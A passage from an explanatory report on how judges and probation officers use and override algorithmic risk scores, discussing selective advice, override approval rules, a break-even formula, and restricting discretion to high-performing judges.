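The model assumes that, without pressure to comply, the judge would weigh the evidence perfectly. Since the court cares about $J$ and $R$ but not about $D$, the pressure can then only make decisions worse. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did not weigh the evidence perfectly, and for judges like them, some pressure to comply could prevent more mistakes than it causes. It could also help where judges are too harsh because they fear blame.

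### When to withhold advice

McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a court should less often give whichever recommendation distorts judges' decisions more. For example, if judges are afraid to reject advice to detain, the algorithm should recommend detention only at a higher level of risk. They also suggest giving no advice when the algorithm is least certain, because its advice is then least useful and the judge's private information is most likely to matter.

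Suppose an algorithm puts 100 defendants at 55% risk of misconduct. The judge learns something reassuring about 50 of them, whose true risk is 40%, and something worrying about the other 50, whose true risk is 70%. If the court recommends detention and the risk level at which the judge jails defendants falls to 33%, she jails all 100, including 45 who would have behaved. If the court makes no recommendation and she knows this means the case is borderline, she releases the 50 lower-risk defendants. Of those, 20 commit misconduct, and 15 of the 50 she jails would have behaved, so she makes 35 mistakes instead of 45.

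Withholding advice about clearly dangerous people would be a bad idea. Suppose another 100 defendants average 80% risk, half of them at 70% and half at 90%. With a recommendation to detain, the judge jails them all and makes 20 mistakes, because 20 of them would not have committed misconduct. If the court gives her no recommendation and she takes them for borderline cases, she releases the 50 who seem reassuring. Of those, 35 commit misconduct, and 5 of the 50 she jails would not have, so she makes 40 mistakes.

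In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested selective advice on 1,096 online workers. Each participant estimated the risk of misconduct for 50 released defendants. In one version, participants made a first estimate and saw the risk score only if a second model, using that estimate, predicted that the score was likely to be more accurate. They saw the score in 37% of cases.

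| When participants saw the score | Average accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 |
| In randomly chosen cases | 0.755 |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.801 |

Selective advice beat constant advice by a small margin, but random advice did worse than both, so showing the score less often did not help by itself. Participants who always saw the score also learned to imitate it. The algorithm never gave a score of 0%, and these participants almost never answered 0% either. People working without the score gave that answer 10.5% of the time and were unusually accurate when they did. Participants with selective advice answered 0% about as often as people without the score.

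Selective advice also changed the kinds of mistakes people made. Noti and Chen counted an estimate above 30% as high risk. With selective advice, participants wrongly gave high-risk ratings to 23% of the people who committed no misconduct, compared with 38% under constant advice. But they missed 51% of those who did commit misconduct, compared with 42% under constant advice. A court that cares mostly about preventing misconduct might reasonably prefer constant advice, even though it was less accurate on average.

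Another approach is to aim the advice at cases where people need help. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in a hiring game with 1,083 online participants. The participants knew which job each invented applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the applicants for engineering jobs were good hires, so participants needed advice only about applicants for sales and communications jobs.

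The standard algorithm recommended hiring a personality type if at least half of the people with it were good. The redesigned algorithm applied the same rule but left out engineers. It therefore recommended rejecting one type that the standard algorithm would hire, which was bad advice about the engineers of that type but good advice about most of the others.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Recommendations overridden |
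|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | |
| Standard | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Standard, with some withheld | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Redesigned | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Redesigned, with some withheld | 80.1% | 28.2% |

Participants overrode the redesigned advice more often than the standard advice but made better decisions, because they knew when to ignore it. An agency that treated a low override rate as a sign of success would have wrongly chosen the standard algorithm. Withholding some of the standard advice helped, but doing the same with the redesigned advice brought no further gain.

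A court would find this much harder to copy. McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what participants could see and which applicants were good, and they showed participants how job and personality determined the right answer. They also excluded about a third of people, who had failed a comprehension check. A court rarely knows what a judge has noticed about a defendant, and it never learns how jailed defendants would have behaved if released.

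### Using a score to check a hunch

*The Intuitive-Override Model* (DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues, 2021) uses "override" to mean overriding one's own intuition rather than a risk score. According to the model, which comes from earlier experiments with judges, judges usually decide by intuition but can stop and think instead. DeMichele and colleagues suggest that a risk score could prompt judges to stop and think.

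In interviews in three American jurisdictions that were early users of the Public Safety Assessment, judges who liked the tool often said that it confirmed what they had already decided. A judge who uses a score this way is not using it to question a hunch. These judges also often said that the tool would be most useful to less experienced colleagues, and one called it "fantastic" for judges who lacked the confidence to look deeper.

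Judges also described when they would reject a recommendation. Some wanted to be harsher if a victim of domestic violence was afraid or the case involved a weapon. Another was inclined to release people who kept returning to court on public nuisance charges, even though the tool rated them very high risk. These could be good reasons, but DeMichele and colleagues had no consistent data on how often judges followed the tool, and they did not test whether the tool made anyone think harder.

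The judges wanted to know how accurate the tool and their own decisions were on local cases. One guessed that judges alone were right 50% of the time, the tool 60%, and the two together 80%. DeMichele and colleagues recommend regular exchanges between researchers and judges, which could replace such guesses with data, but they didn't test this either. Feedback after each case worked badly for Green and Chen's online workers, so summaries of many decisions may be safer.

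### Reasons, approval and limits

Rules requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval did not stop federal probation officers from making uninformative overrides. We can't tell whether the rules made such overrides rarer, because there was no comparison group without the rules.

The written reasons at least showed that officers often cited factors the score already measured. When an officer cites a drug problem, a supervisor could ask what she knows about it that the score does not reflect. That would be a stricter test than asking whether the problem is real.

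An approval rule also discourages overrides by making them more work. Suppose, in the earlier example with $J$ and $R$ both 1, that releasing someone against advice takes paperwork that the judge counts as a loss of 0.2. She now releases people against advice only if their risk is 40% or less. She still overrides the recommendation for someone at 30%, but no longer does so for someone at 45%, because the expected gain is too small to justify the paperwork.

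Requiring extra paperwork for overrides works well if officials are most accurate when they are most confident, because they will give up their weakest overrides. But Green and Chen's more confident participants tended to do worse. If the same is true of officials, the paperwork could discourage the careful ones while the overconfident ones keep overriding. It could also lead officials to accept wrong scores, as may have happened in Allegheny County.

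The effect of limiting the override rate also depends on which overrides officials give up. The hiring managers who made the most exceptions got worse results, but their companies did not impose a cap, so we can't infer what a cap would have done. An agency could find out by first introducing a cap or an approval rule in randomly chosen offices. This would also produce some of the evidence that Green wants agencies to provide before they rely on human oversight.

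### The break-even share

Suppose a court's officials override 200 recommendations a year. Eighty of these overrides are helpful because they correct a wrong recommendation, and 120 are harmful because they replace a right one. The court is considering three approval rules that would block different shares of the helpful and harmful overrides.

| Rule | Helpful overrides blocked | Harmful overrides blocked | Change in correct decisions | Break-even share |
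|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks both kinds equally | 40 (50%) | 60 (50%) | +20 | 50% |
| Catches mistakes | 24 (30%) | 72 (60%) | +48 | 67% |
| Discourages careful officials | 48 (60%) | 36 (30%) | −12 | 33% |

The break-even share is the share of helpful overrides at which a rule does as much harm as good. If a rule blocks a fraction $a$ of the helpful overrides and $b$ of the harmful ones, it improves accuracy when the helpful share is below

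$$\frac{b}{a+b}$$

In this court, 40% of overrides are helpful, so the rule that catches mistakes is worth having, but the one that discourages careful officials is not. Even the best of the three rules prevents 24 corrections, which leaves the people in those cases worse off.

The answer also depends on how bad the court considers each mistake. Suppose all 200 overrides are harsher than recommended, so a helpful one prevents misconduct and a harmful one jails someone needlessly. If the court thinks misconduct is twice as bad as needless jail, the break-even share for the rule that blocks helpful and harmful overrides equally falls from 50% to 33%. The rule would then do more harm than good.

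The selective labels problem would make this calculation hard for a real court whose overrides are mostly harsher than the algorithm's recommendations, but a probation office could come closer to doing it.

### Discretion for officials with a good record

A court could also let only its best judges override. A rough estimate for the mid-Atlantic city, assuming equal caseloads, is that making the 43 judges outside the high-skill group follow the algorithm's ranking at their own release rates would lower the average misconduct rate across all 62 judges by about 2.4 points. Also taking discretion away from the 19 high-skill judges would raise it by about 0.5 points.

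Most of the benefit would therefore come from restricting the weaker judges. The real gains would probably be smaller, because some of the judges with the best results were lucky. Judges in the study averaged about 600 cases each over three and a half years, which was too few to identify the best 10% reliably, and a new judge would have no record.

If the court measured judges only by misconduct among the people they released, judges could earn the right to override the algorithm by jailing almost everyone. Comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate would remove that incentive.
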